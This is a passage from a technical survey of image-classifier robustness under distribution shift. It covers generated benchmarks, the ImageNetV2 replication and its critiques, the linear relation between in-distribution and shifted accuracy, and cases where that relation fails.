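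1. **Imitate ImageNet.** The team taught Stable Diffusion a new "word" for each class, fitted to ImageNet's own photographs. ResNet-50's accuracy on the resulting unshifted pictures rose from 68% to 74%.
2. **Train sliders.** For each of 100 classes and 14 shifts, the team trained a small set of additional weights. Eight shifts are styles, such as cartoon or tattoo, and six are weather conditions, such as snow or fog. With $\theta$ for the generator's weights, the slider adds $s \cdot \theta_{\text{LoRA}}$, and a larger $s$ gives a stronger shift. The slider stays off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, which fix the layout of the picture.
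3. **Generate.** With 50 random starting points and six strengths from 0 to 2.5, this gave 420,000 pictures.
4. **Filter.** Two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, compared each picture with its class name and with its unshifted version. On pictures that people had labelled by hand, the filter removed 88% of those that no longer showed the class and 12% of the good ones. A filter based on CLIP alone removed 36% of the good ones. In the end 192,168 pictures remained.
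5. **Check by hand.** People looked at 300 random pictures from the final set and found three that did not show the right class.

The team tested more than 40 classifiers. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the 14 shifts.

| Model | ImageNet validation set | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.2 | 91 | 89 | 80 | 72 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8 | 93 | 92 | 85 | 79 |
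| DINOv2 ViT-L | 86.4 | 92 | 92 | 89 | 86 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0 | 87 | 87 | 85 | 82 |

The losses at low strength are small partly because the shift is often invisible. People could clearly identify it in 24% of pictures at strength 1 and in 84% at strength 2.5.

*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) extends attribute editing to segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. *SeFaR* (2026), a paper on robustness testing, builds on earlier work, including ImageNet-D and CNS-Bench.

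### When the generator draws the wrong object

If a generator draws a spoon when the prompt asks for a ladle, a model that correctly answers "spoon" is marked wrong. Keeping only the images that a model fails on increases the share of these errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 generated images show the wrong object, and a model misclassifies another 30 that are correctly drawn. The wrong drawings make up 2% of all the images but 40% of the failures. ImageNet-D therefore depends heavily on its human check, and with 91% agreement, some labels may still be doubtful. These labels matter little when a model scores 12%, but more when two chat models are a few points apart.

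An image can also start to resemble another class as the shift grows. In CNS-Bench, many models fail abruptly on cartoons at strength 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the models may be predicting "comic book", which is an ImageNet class and would be a defensible answer.

Automatic filters can bias results toward the models they use. To limit this bias, CNS-Bench avoids filters trained on ImageNet, but its filter uses CLIP and DINOv2, and the ten models with the best relative corruption errors are all versions of these two. Their broad training data may explain this, but a filter that discards images they can't recognise should also improve their results, the opposite of the effect ImageNet-A's filter has on ResNet-50.

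### When a model fails on the generator's traces

Image generators leave detectable traces in their pictures. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained to sort pictures into four sources was right every time, even after heavy blurring. In *TRIG* (2026), 24 participants ranked real photographs clearly above the output of eight generators for realistic texture. A classifier could therefore fail on a generated picture of a dog in snow because of the way the generator draws fur, rather than because of the snow.

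The usual test for traces left by the generator is to measure accuracy on generated pictures without the shift. CNS-Bench looks sound by this test. ResNet-50 scores 91% at strength 0, where there is no shift, compared with 80.2% on real validation photographs, although the 100 classes seem easier than the full 1,000 and the filter has removed some hard pictures. Measuring the drop from strength 0 also cancels traces that are equally present at every strength, but not traces that grow as the slider moves the generator's weights further from their normal values.

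Fewer studies compare generated images with real photographs. Dünkel et al. trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs with labelled changes such as bad weather. It scored about 95% on images with generated weather up to strength 1.5, but 68.4% on 500 real bad-weather photographs. They attribute the gap to other differences in the real photographs, such as poor image quality. Generated snow may also be too easy, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

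Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with 111,098 generated pictures that were easy for the reference models. Its accuracy rose by 19.3 points on ImageNet-D but only 4.6 on ObjectNet. Adding the same number of ordinary ImageNet pictures raised accuracy by 1.8 and 3.3 points, respectively. Most of the gain on ImageNet-D did not carry over to ObjectNet's real photographs, which suggests that the network had partly learned the generator's style or the odd combinations in its pictures.

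### Do the rankings match?

*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) sets a minimum standard for any synthetic test: it must put models in the same order as real data does, even if the scores differ. Spearman's rank correlation measures this. For $n$ models, with $d_i$ for the difference between model $i$'s positions on the two tests,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

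A correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order on both test sets, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. The correlations below use the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues list for each model on ImageNet, ObjectNet and ImageNet-D. The table leaves out the chat models because they chose between only two answers.

| Models compared | ImageNet and ObjectNet | ImageNet-D and ObjectNet |
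|---|---|---|
| 17 classifiers without CLIP | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| The same 17 plus three CLIP models | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Among the 17 ordinary classifiers, ImageNet accuracy predicts the order on ObjectNet's real household photographs almost perfectly, and ImageNet-D predicts it considerably worse. Wide ResNet-50 ranks 5th on ObjectNet but 13th on ImageNet-D. It is a wider version of ResNet-50, one of the four filter models, so it probably shares many of that model's mistakes. The 17 scores on ImageNet-D also lie between 7% and 15%, where small differences can change the ranking. ImageNet-D predicts the ObjectNet order better once the CLIP models are included. They score highest on both test sets, even though their ImageNet accuracy is middling and three of the four filter models are versions of CLIP.

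CNS-Bench may not give a single model ranking that can be compared with a ranking on real images. On its painting shift, an ordinary vision transformer beats competing models at low strength but does worse than them at high strength, so a ranking on real paintings would match the CNS-Bench ranking at only some strengths.

The PUG team reports no statistically significant correlation between accuracy on real ImageNet photographs and accuracy on any rendered factor. The correlations range from −0.10 for texture to 0.61 for camera roll. The published p-values imply a sample of only nine models, for which a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant. The test could therefore have missed moderately strong correlations for several factors.

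## The linear relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy

Ordinary classifiers rank in almost the same order on ImageNet and ObjectNet. The relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy is often tighter than a shared ranking, and models fall close to a straight line when one accuracy is plotted against the other. Recht and colleagues found such a line in 2019 with ImageNetV2, their rebuilt test set.

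### How the team rebuilt the test set

The team copied the validation set rather than the training set. Almost all the validation images came from Flickr, while the training images came from several search engines.

1. **Search.** The team searched Flickr for every synonym of each class name. They started with photographs from the year after ImageNet's final release in July 2012, to avoid near-copies of the old ones. They sorted the results by upload date, because Flickr's relevance ranking might depend on a model trained on ImageNet. This gave 208,145 candidates.
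2. **Vote.** Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 pictures and ticked those that showed the class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who ticked it is its *selection frequency*. Each grid also contained some original validation pictures, so the team could measure old and new pictures with the same workers.
3. **Match.** For each class, the team sorted the old pictures into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new ones in the same proportions. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that range.
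4. **Review.** The researchers checked every picture by hand and replaced bad ones, over 33 rounds. In one round, about half of the great white sharks were museum models or statues, so they swapped some for live sharks. The review raised accuracy by about 4 points, so it did not cause the drop.

The matching step has a large effect on the scores. The team also built two easier versions from the same candidates, one with pictures whose selection frequency was above 0.7 and one with the ten most-selected pictures per class. The original validation pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

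| Version of ImageNetV2 | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency, the standard version | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 |

### Lower scores in almost the same order

The table lists accuracy in percent for six of the models that Recht and colleagues tested on the standard version. Fisher vectors are an image-classification method that predates deep learning.

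| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Rank on ImageNet | Rank on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 63.3 | 37 | 39 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 65 | 65 |

Every model lost at least ten points, yet hardly any moved more than a few places. The team summarised the relation with a straight line:

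$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

For ResNet-50 this gives 64.3%, one point above the measured score. The error is at most 1.5 points for the five networks in the table. A slope of 1.11 means each extra point on ImageNet comes with about 1.11 extra points on ImageNetV2.

### Engstrom's objection: noisy votes

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the matching step accidentally made the new pictures harder. They compare it to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that match the rigged coins' record of ten heads, about one in a thousand. Each fair coin kept still has only a 50% chance of landing heads on the next flip.

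Ten votes are a similarly noisy measure of how recognisable a picture is. Most Flickr candidates are less recognisable than ImageNet's pictures, which had already passed a quality filter. A candidate that scores 0.75 is therefore more likely than a validation picture with the same score to have been overrated by chance.

In a simplified model, the new set is a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered Flickr one. With $s$ for a picture's true selection frequency, $n$ for the number of votes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the shape of the Flickr distribution,

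$$p_{\text{V2}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 2$, as in the team's illustration, ten votes leave 29% of the mixture unfiltered and forty votes leave 9%. No finite number of votes removes the bias entirely.

To test the idea, the team collected 40 new votes per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet pictures and 80.7% for ImageNetV2 pictures, whereas in the original experiment ImageNetV2 had been slightly higher, at 73% against 71%. Both averages probably rose because the team paid workers more and admitted only those with good records. The workers could not tell which set a picture came from, so these changes should hardly affect the difference between the sets. The original votes also fit the theory, since the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points when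 the team repeated the matching with five votes per picture instead of ten.

The team then reweighted the ImageNetV2 images to match ImageNet's selection frequencies. Without correcting for noise in the 40 votes, this reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. The jackknife, a standard correction for the remaining noise, reduced it to 4.6, and a fuller statistical model of the votes reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5. The last figure depends on the most assumptions, but even the simplest calculation halves the drop. The correction does not change scores on the published set, where ResNet-50 still gets 63.3%.

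The corrected accuracies still fall on a line, but its slope is 1.01 ± 0.09, compared with 1.13 ± 0.05 before the correction. This weakens one argument against overfitting, that newer models lose less accuracy than older ones, but it isn't evidence for overfitting. Engstrom and colleagues say the remaining 3.6-point drop could come from overfitting, real differences between the images, or noise they did not model, such as some workers selecting more images than others.

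### Harder for models, but not for trained people

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) mainly compares people with models, but it also bears on this dispute. All four ImageNetV2 authors later worked on this study. Three people first reviewed 182,597 predictions by 72 models and marked every correct one, so a photograph of a desk could also count as "screen" or "mouse". Five trained people then labelled 1,000 pictures from each set.

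Each person's accuracy on the two sets differed by less than one point, while ResNet-50's fell from 84.2% to 75.7%. Across all models, the drop was 5 to 8 points. The five people were the paper's authors. Three of them had seen the images months earlier, but the other two had not and got the same result.

These results do not contradict Engstrom's, because a crowd worker scanning a grid of 48 pictures may miss an object that a trained person finds. The results do suggest that the extra difficulty comes from weaknesses in current models rather than from the pictures themselves.

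The later study also shows that scoring rules explain part of the drop, which was smaller when any valid label counted as correct. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, call images with several valid labels a primary cause. They tested 315 models, allowing each as many answers per image as the image has valid labels, and the gap shrank substantially. However, 5 to 8 points of the drop remained in Shankar's study, which suggests that multiple labels are only part of the cause.

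The size of that part is hard to determine because annotators disagree about how many pictures have several labels. Shankar and colleagues counted 18.2% of the ImageNet validation pictures they reviewed, while Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, counted 33.3%. For ImageNetV2, *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports almost 48%. Volkov's team also found that about 12% of the original ImageNet labels are wrong, and that such problems carry over to test sets derived from ImageNet.

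### Why researchers rescale accuracy

The linear fit for ImageNetV2 is accurate for networks between AlexNet and PNASNet but not outside that range. It predicts 18.8% accuracy for Fisher vectors, which the main plots omit, but their measured accuracy is 24.1%. For a model with 10% accuracy on ImageNet, it predicts an impossible −9%.

The cause is that accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%. A step of one point also means different things at different levels. Going from 50% to 51% removes one mistake in 50, and going from 95% to 96% removes one in five. Researchers therefore stretch the scale near its ends before they fit a line. One way is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

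$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At 80% accuracy a model is right four times for every mistake, so the logit is $\ln(0.80/0.20) = \ln 4 = 1.39$. The other common choice is the probit, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. The probit is measured in standard deviations from the centre.

| Accuracy | Right answers per mistake | Logit | Probit |
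|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 | 0.84 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 | 1.64 |

On the logit scale, the step from 95% to 96% accuracy is 0.23 and the step from 50% to 51% is 0.04. The logit and probit scales have nearly the same shape, so the choice between them rarely matters. Taori and colleagues use the logit, and Miller and colleagues use the probit.

Recht and colleagues found that a probit line fits all their models, including Fisher vectors. A simple check supports this. A probit line through only AlexNet and PNASNet is roughly

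$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = 0.94\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}) - 0.31$$

and it gives about 25% for Fisher vectors, within a point or so of the measured 24.1%, although they lie more than 20 points below AlexNet on ImageNet.

### Three thousand models

Miller and colleagues tested whether the linear relation holds beyond one rebuilt test set and beyond convolutional networks. They ran over 100,000 evaluations of more than 3,000 models, including nearest neighbours (which gives an image the label of the most similar training images), random forests, convolutional networks and vision transformers. Most of these experiments used CIFAR-10, whose small images take less compute to train on. Many models of different kinds fell on the same line.

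The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in rescaled shifted accuracy that the line explains. A value of 1 means every model lies exactly on the line.

| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
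| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Later images, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-rendered household objects | The same objects with changed light and texture | 39 | 0.975 |

Other shifts, including some kinds of artificial noise, gave looser fits or no linear relation. On natural ImageNet shifts, Taori and colleagues fitted lines to 78 standard models and found an $r^2$ of 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet. For two sets of video frames, $r^2$ was 0.95 and 0.83, the lower value coming from a set whose classes match ImageNet's poorly.

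A high $R^2$ is partly due to the wide range of model accuracies, from AlexNet's to the best network's. A scatter of one percentage point barely lowers $R^2$ over that range, but it can reverse the order of two nearly tied models. ResNet-50, for example, is half a point more accurate than DenseNet-169 on ImageNet but about half a point less accurate on ImageNetV2, where the sampling error alone is about one point.

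Miller and colleagues turned the finding into a conjecture that later experiments can refute. For models that simply minimise average error on the original training data, there should be a slope $a$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$\left|\,\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}} - \Phi\!\left(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b\right)\right| \le 1\%$$

for shifts such as ImageNet to ImageNetV2.

### Changes that move a model along the line

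Besides changing the architecture, developers usually improve a classifier by tuning its settings, training it longer or giving it more images. Miller and colleagues varied these three factors separately on CIFAR-10 and tested the models on CIFAR-10.2. For settings, they changed model size, regularisation (penalties that discourage memorising) and the optimisation method. For training length, they scored each network after every pass through the training data. For the amount of data, they trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the images. In all three experiments the models stayed on the original line, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. The pattern also held for CINIC-10, artificial fog, the rendered objects and the satellite images.

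Taori and colleagues trained models on subsets of ImageNet, either cutting the number of images per class by factors of 2 to 32 or keeping only 500, 250 or 125 classes. Smaller training sets lowered accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the models stayed on the same linear trend.

The relation can be used to predict a model's accuracy on a shifted test set from its ordinary accuracy. Suppose someone stops training a ResNet-50 early, when its ImageNet accuracy is 56.5%, the same as AlexNet's. If the CIFAR-10 result on training time carries over to ImageNet, the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNetV2 will be close to AlexNet's 44.0%, although the two networks differ greatly in depth and design.

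The data experiments test only the effect of adding more images of the same kind. Pretraining on a different dataset sometimes moves a model off the line.

### Predictable accuracy is not equal accuracy

If a shift did not affect accuracy, every model would lie on the diagonal, $y = x$. All 78 of Taori's standard models lie below it on ImageNetV2. The $R^2$ of 0.996 measures how closely the models follow their own line, regardless of how far that line is below the diagonal. A network that scores 76% on ImageNet is predicted to score about 64% on ImageNetV2, which raises its error rate from 24% to about 36%.

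The gap in percentage points between ordinary and shifted accuracy can also shrink without any gain in robustness. Suppose a shift lowers the logit of every model's accuracy by 0.6, which is about what ResNet-50 loses on ImageNetV2. A model at 50% then falls to 35%, one at 80% falls to 69%, and one at 95% falls to 91%. The loss shrinks from 15 points to 4 only because the same change in logit is a smaller change in accuracy near 100%.

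Among the real networks, PNASNet loses 10.7 points on ImageNetV2 and AlexNet loses 12.5, so PNASNet, the newer network, looks more robust. On the logit scale PNASNet loses 0.62 and AlexNet 0.50, so the order reverses. A smaller drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a training method has made a model more robust. It is better to compare the model's accuracy on the shifted test set with the accuracy that the line predicts.

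## Why the relation holds and where it fails

The older theory of distribution shift does not predict a line. It only limits how far apart a model's two accuracies can be. With $D$ for the training distribution, $D'$ for the shifted one and $d$ for a distance between them, a typical result is

$$|\text{acc}_D(f) - \text{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D')$$

A model's accuracy on two distributions can differ by at most their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. The worst-hit models lost about 14 points on ImageNetV2, so the distance is at least 0.14. The bound therefore allows a model with 76% on ImageNet to score anything from 62% to 90% on ImageNetV2, whereas real networks at 76% score within about a point of 64%. Miller and colleagues point out that such bounds make OOD accuracy predictable only when it nearly equals ID accuracy.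 Explaining a line well below the diagonal requires further assumptions about the shift or the models.

### A Gaussian model of the line

Miller and colleagues make assumptions about the shift. Their model has two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Each image is a list of $d$ numbers. The images of one class cluster around a centre $\mu$ and those of the other around $-\mu$, with bell-curve noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction:

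$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

The shift multiplies the centres by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$. It also moves the centres by a distance $\beta$ along a random direction $\Delta$, a vector of length 1:

$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma$$

A linear classifier has a list of weights $\theta$ and answers with the sign of $\theta^\top x$. It is right when $y\,\theta^\top x$ is positive. That quantity follows a bell curve with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\lVert\theta\rVert\sigma$, so

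$$\text{acc}_D(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\lVert\theta\rVert\,\sigma}\right)$$

Replacing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with their shifted values and taking the probit of both sides gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D'}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_D) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier. The second term scatters the classifiers around the line, by an amount that depends on how far $\Delta$ points along $\theta$. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction barely overlaps with any fixed one, and the typical overlap is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The theorem states that for a classifier chosen independently of $\Delta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

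$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D'}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_D)\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

Suppose the slope is 0.7. A classifier with 84.1% ID accuracy is at 1 on the probit scale, so its predicted accuracy after the shift is 0.7 on that scale, or 75.8%. A classifier with 97.7% ID accuracy goes from 2 to 1.4, or 91.9%. If $\beta/(\gamma\sigma)$ is 1 and $d$ is 100,000, the 75.8% prediction is off by at most about a quarter of a percentage point with 95% probability. If $d$ is 1,000, it could be off by nearly 3 points.

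In a simulation with this slope and 100,000 dimensions, linear classifiers fell on the predicted line. Nearest neighbours and random forests also fell on it, although the theorem does not cover them.

The model explains why the line is straight on probit axes, but it does not reproduce the line for ImageNetV2. Its line has no offset, so it predicts that a classifier with 50% accuracy on the original test set will also have 50% on the new one. The ImageNetV2 line has a slope of about 0.95 and an offset of about −0.31, which puts the same classifier at about 38%. The model also relies on the strong assumptions that one value of $\alpha$ applies to everything that separates the classes, that the noise keeps its shape, and that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifiers.

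### Models that make the same mistakes

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) gives an earlier explanation, which treats each test set as a mixture of easy and hard images. If two test sets differ only in their proportions of easy and hard images, and accuracy on the hard images rises linearly with accuracy on the easy ones, then accuracy on one set is a linear function of accuracy on the other. The paper offers this as an illustration, not as the true cause.

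In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) make the testable assumption that a more accurate model rarely misclassifies an image that a less accurate one classifies correctly. If models with 70% and 80% accuracy made independent mistakes, the less accurate one would be right and the more accurate one wrong on 14% of images. Among 66 ImageNet networks, the share of such images was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs.

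They also assume that, for any three models, the share of images with a given pattern of right and wrong answers does not change too much between the two test sets. From ImageNet to ImageNetV2, these shares shrank by at most 31% or grew by at most 38%, give or take less than one percentage point.

Together, the two assumptions imply that the models' accuracies on the two test sets fall close to a line. Suppose models A, B and C have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% on the original test set, and each correctly classifies every image that the weaker models do. B then also classifies a group of images that A misses, 10% of the total, and C classifies another 10% that B misses. On the new test set, each group's share of the images can change only within the limits, so the gain from A to B cannot differ too much from the gain from B to C. With the ImageNetV2 limits, B is at most 5.5 points from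 the line through A and C.

Neither assumption is enough on its own. In one of Mania and Sra's invented examples, the test sets are as close as ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the models make independent mistakes. The three accuracies become 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts B 16 points off the line. In another, the models are perfectly ordered but the shift is large, and B is 20 points off.

The guarantee is looser than the observed fit. Suppose that for any two models, the weaker is right and the stronger wrong on at most 5% of images. The guarantee then allows three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% to lie up to 4.2 points from the best line. The probit line for ImageNetV2 fits every network within about one point. Mania and Sra also do not explain why models make such similar mistakes.

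An example from Miller and colleagues shows why the similarity matters. When ResNet-50's answer is replaced with a random class on half the images, its accuracy falls to about 38% on ImageNet and 32% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts only about 28% on ImageNetV2 for a 38% model, so the altered network is 4 points above it. The network also violates Mania and Sra's assumption, because it is now less accurate than AlexNet but is still right on at least 10% of the images that AlexNet gets wrong.

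### Predicting OOD accuracy without labels

Researchers need labels for the shifted images to draw the line, but with those labels they could simply measure accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) instead uses agreement, which can be measured without labels: the share of images on which two networks give the same answer, whether right or wrong. When accuracies fall on a line, the agreements of pairs of networks also do, with nearly the same slope and offset, and when accuracies do not, agreements do not either.

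The prediction method has three steps:

1. Measure the agreement of many pairs of networks on ordinary images and on unlabelled shifted images.
2. Fit a line to these agreements on probit axes.
3. Use the line to convert each network's ordinary accuracy into a predicted OOD accuracy.

ResNet-50 has 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet. From this, the agreement line for ImageNetV2 predicts 66.1% accuracy there, compared with a measured 63.3%. The table gives the fitted lines from Baek and colleagues. The last column is the average error, in percentage points, of a refined version of the prediction that also uses each network's agreement with the others.

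| Shift | Accuracy: slope, offset | Accuracy: $R^2$ | Agreement: slope, offset | Agreement: $R^2$ | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.95, −0.31 | 0.997 | 0.97, −0.27 | 0.993 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.83, −0.23 | 0.995 | 0.87, −0.24 | 0.996 | 1.5 |
| Later satellite images | 0.95, −0.16 | 0.998 | 0.95, −0.12 | 0.995 | 1.3 |
| Wildlife cameras at new sites | 0.70, −0.04 | 0.738 | 0.41, −0.09 | 0.424 | 5.0 |
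| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.37, 0.05 | 0.263 | 0.38, 0.08 | 0.226 | 5.5 |

The main advantage over other label-free methods is that users can tell when not to trust the prediction, because the agreements scatter instead of falling on a line. Saved checkpoints from one training run work in place of a large collection of networks, with an average error of 3.6 points on ImageNetV2. However, the method depends on neural networks. For random forests, nearest neighbours and other older methods, the accuracy and agreement lines have different slopes and offsets. Baek and colleagues do not explain why, and the Gaussian theorem concerns accuracy, not agreement.

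*ODP Bench* (2025) compared methods that predict a model's performance on shifted data without labels, and found that most do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts.

### Noise that changes the shape of the data

Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random value to each pixel, gives one of the worst fits that Miller and colleagues found. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the fit between accuracy on the original test images and accuracy on noisy versions has an $R^2$ of only 0.44. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so images vary a lot in broad patterns and little in fine detail. Pixel noise adds the same amount of variation to both, which breaks the assumption that their relative amounts of variation stay the same.

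Suppose one classifier relies on a broad pattern with signal 1 and natural spread 1, and another relies on a fine pattern with signal 0.1 and spread 0.1. Both are right 84.1% of the time. Adding noise with a spread of 0.5 lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 81.4% and the second's to 57.8%, so classifiers with equal ID accuracy can differ widely in accuracy under noise.

Miller and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, so that the noise varied most in the directions where the images vary most. $R^2$ rose to 0.93. This is the best evidence for the Gaussian model, because the model predicted the improvement. The explanation is still incomplete, because Miller and colleagues do not know why the corruptions in ImageNet-C give a closer linear fit than the same corruptions on CIFAR-10.

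### Shifts that are not random

In the Gaussian model, a shift in a random direction hardly affects any particular classifier, but an attacker who knows the classifier can choose a harmful direction. Miller and colleagues simulated this by moving the class centres only 0.03 against one classifier's weights, which pushed that classifier far off the line. In 100,000 dimensions, this moves the centres about ten times as far in that direction as a random shift of length 1 typically would. ImageNet-A also breaks the premise that the shift is unrelated to the classifier, because ResNet-50's mistakes determined which pictures went into it, and its trend bends at ResNet-50. Extra training data that resembles the shifted images breaks the premise too, but it helps the model.

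The relation fails on Camelyon17 under a natural shift rather than an adversarial one. Models must decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour, and the OOD images come from a hospital that is not in the training data. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new hospital's images. The spread remained after averaging each model's results over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation reduced it but did not eliminate it, and pretraining on ImageNet did not make the relation tighter.

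A plausible explanation under the Gaussian model is that a change of stain does not shift the images in a random direction. It alters colour and contrast, which one classifier may rely on heavily and another hardly at all. The overlap between the shift and the weights would then be large and differ from model to model. Miller and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Another possible cause of the OOD spread is that many patches come from the same slide and look alike, so the test set holds less information than its size suggests. In a CIFAR-10 experiment that imitated this problem, replacing the test images with altered copies of a few originals increased the OOD spread much more than doing the same to the training images.

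Near-copies can also make the ID score unreliable. An early version of the wildlife-camera dataset iWildCam split its photographs at random between the training set and the ID test set. The cameras shoot in bursts, so some test pictures showed the same animal at the same moment as a training picture. Pretrained models formed a nearly vertical line, with similar high ID scores and widely varying OOD scores. When the dataset's makers split the photographs by date instead, $R^2$ for pretrained models was 0.88. The random split had violated the Gaussian model's assumption that ID accuracy measures performance on fresh samples.

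### When more accurate models do worse

When the plot is scattered, ID accuracy is a poor guide to OOD accuracy. An inverse relation is worse, because the model with the best ID accuracy is then a bad choice for the shifted data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports such relations on Camelyon17.

They started with ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's makers had trained from different random starting points. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using 10 random seeds and 1 to 10 passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ordinary classifiers. They then repeated the retraining with a method that trains 24 copies of the last layer together and penalises copies that respond to the same features, which gave another 24,000.

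Within nearly every one of the ten groups, longer training went with slightly higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. The deliberately varied classifiers covered a wider range, over which OOD accuracy clearly rose with ID accuracy at first and then fell. When the team plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten groups together, the inverse pattern vanished and the points formed a vertical line. The team argues that earlier studies missed inverse relations because they compared fully trained models of different designs, which tend to behave alike.

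The premise that fails here is the single $\alpha$. Suppose two cues separate the classes in training, each with signal 1 and noise 1. One is the object itself, and the other is a background that switches sides in the shifted data. The Gaussian formula gives these accuracies:

| Weight on object | Weight on background | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 91.0% | 67.3% |
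| 1 | 1 | 92.1% | 50.0% |

A spurious correlation is a cue that helps in training but misleads after the shift. In the formula, $\alpha$ is 1 for the object and −1 for the background, so no single slope fits all classifiers.

Teney and colleagues found inverse relations on four of five further datasets. Waterbirds, one of them, was built to reverse the link between birds and backgrounds, but another has a natural shift between research abstracts from different periods. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common such cases are, and they place ImageNetV2 among the mild shifts, where the relation is positive. The trade-off on Camelyon17 can be avoided, since methods that build in knowledge about the task beat the study's best classifiers on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. The evidence is strongest against assuming, without checking, that the relation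 will be positive on a new dataset.

### Are benchmarks with a line the wrong test?

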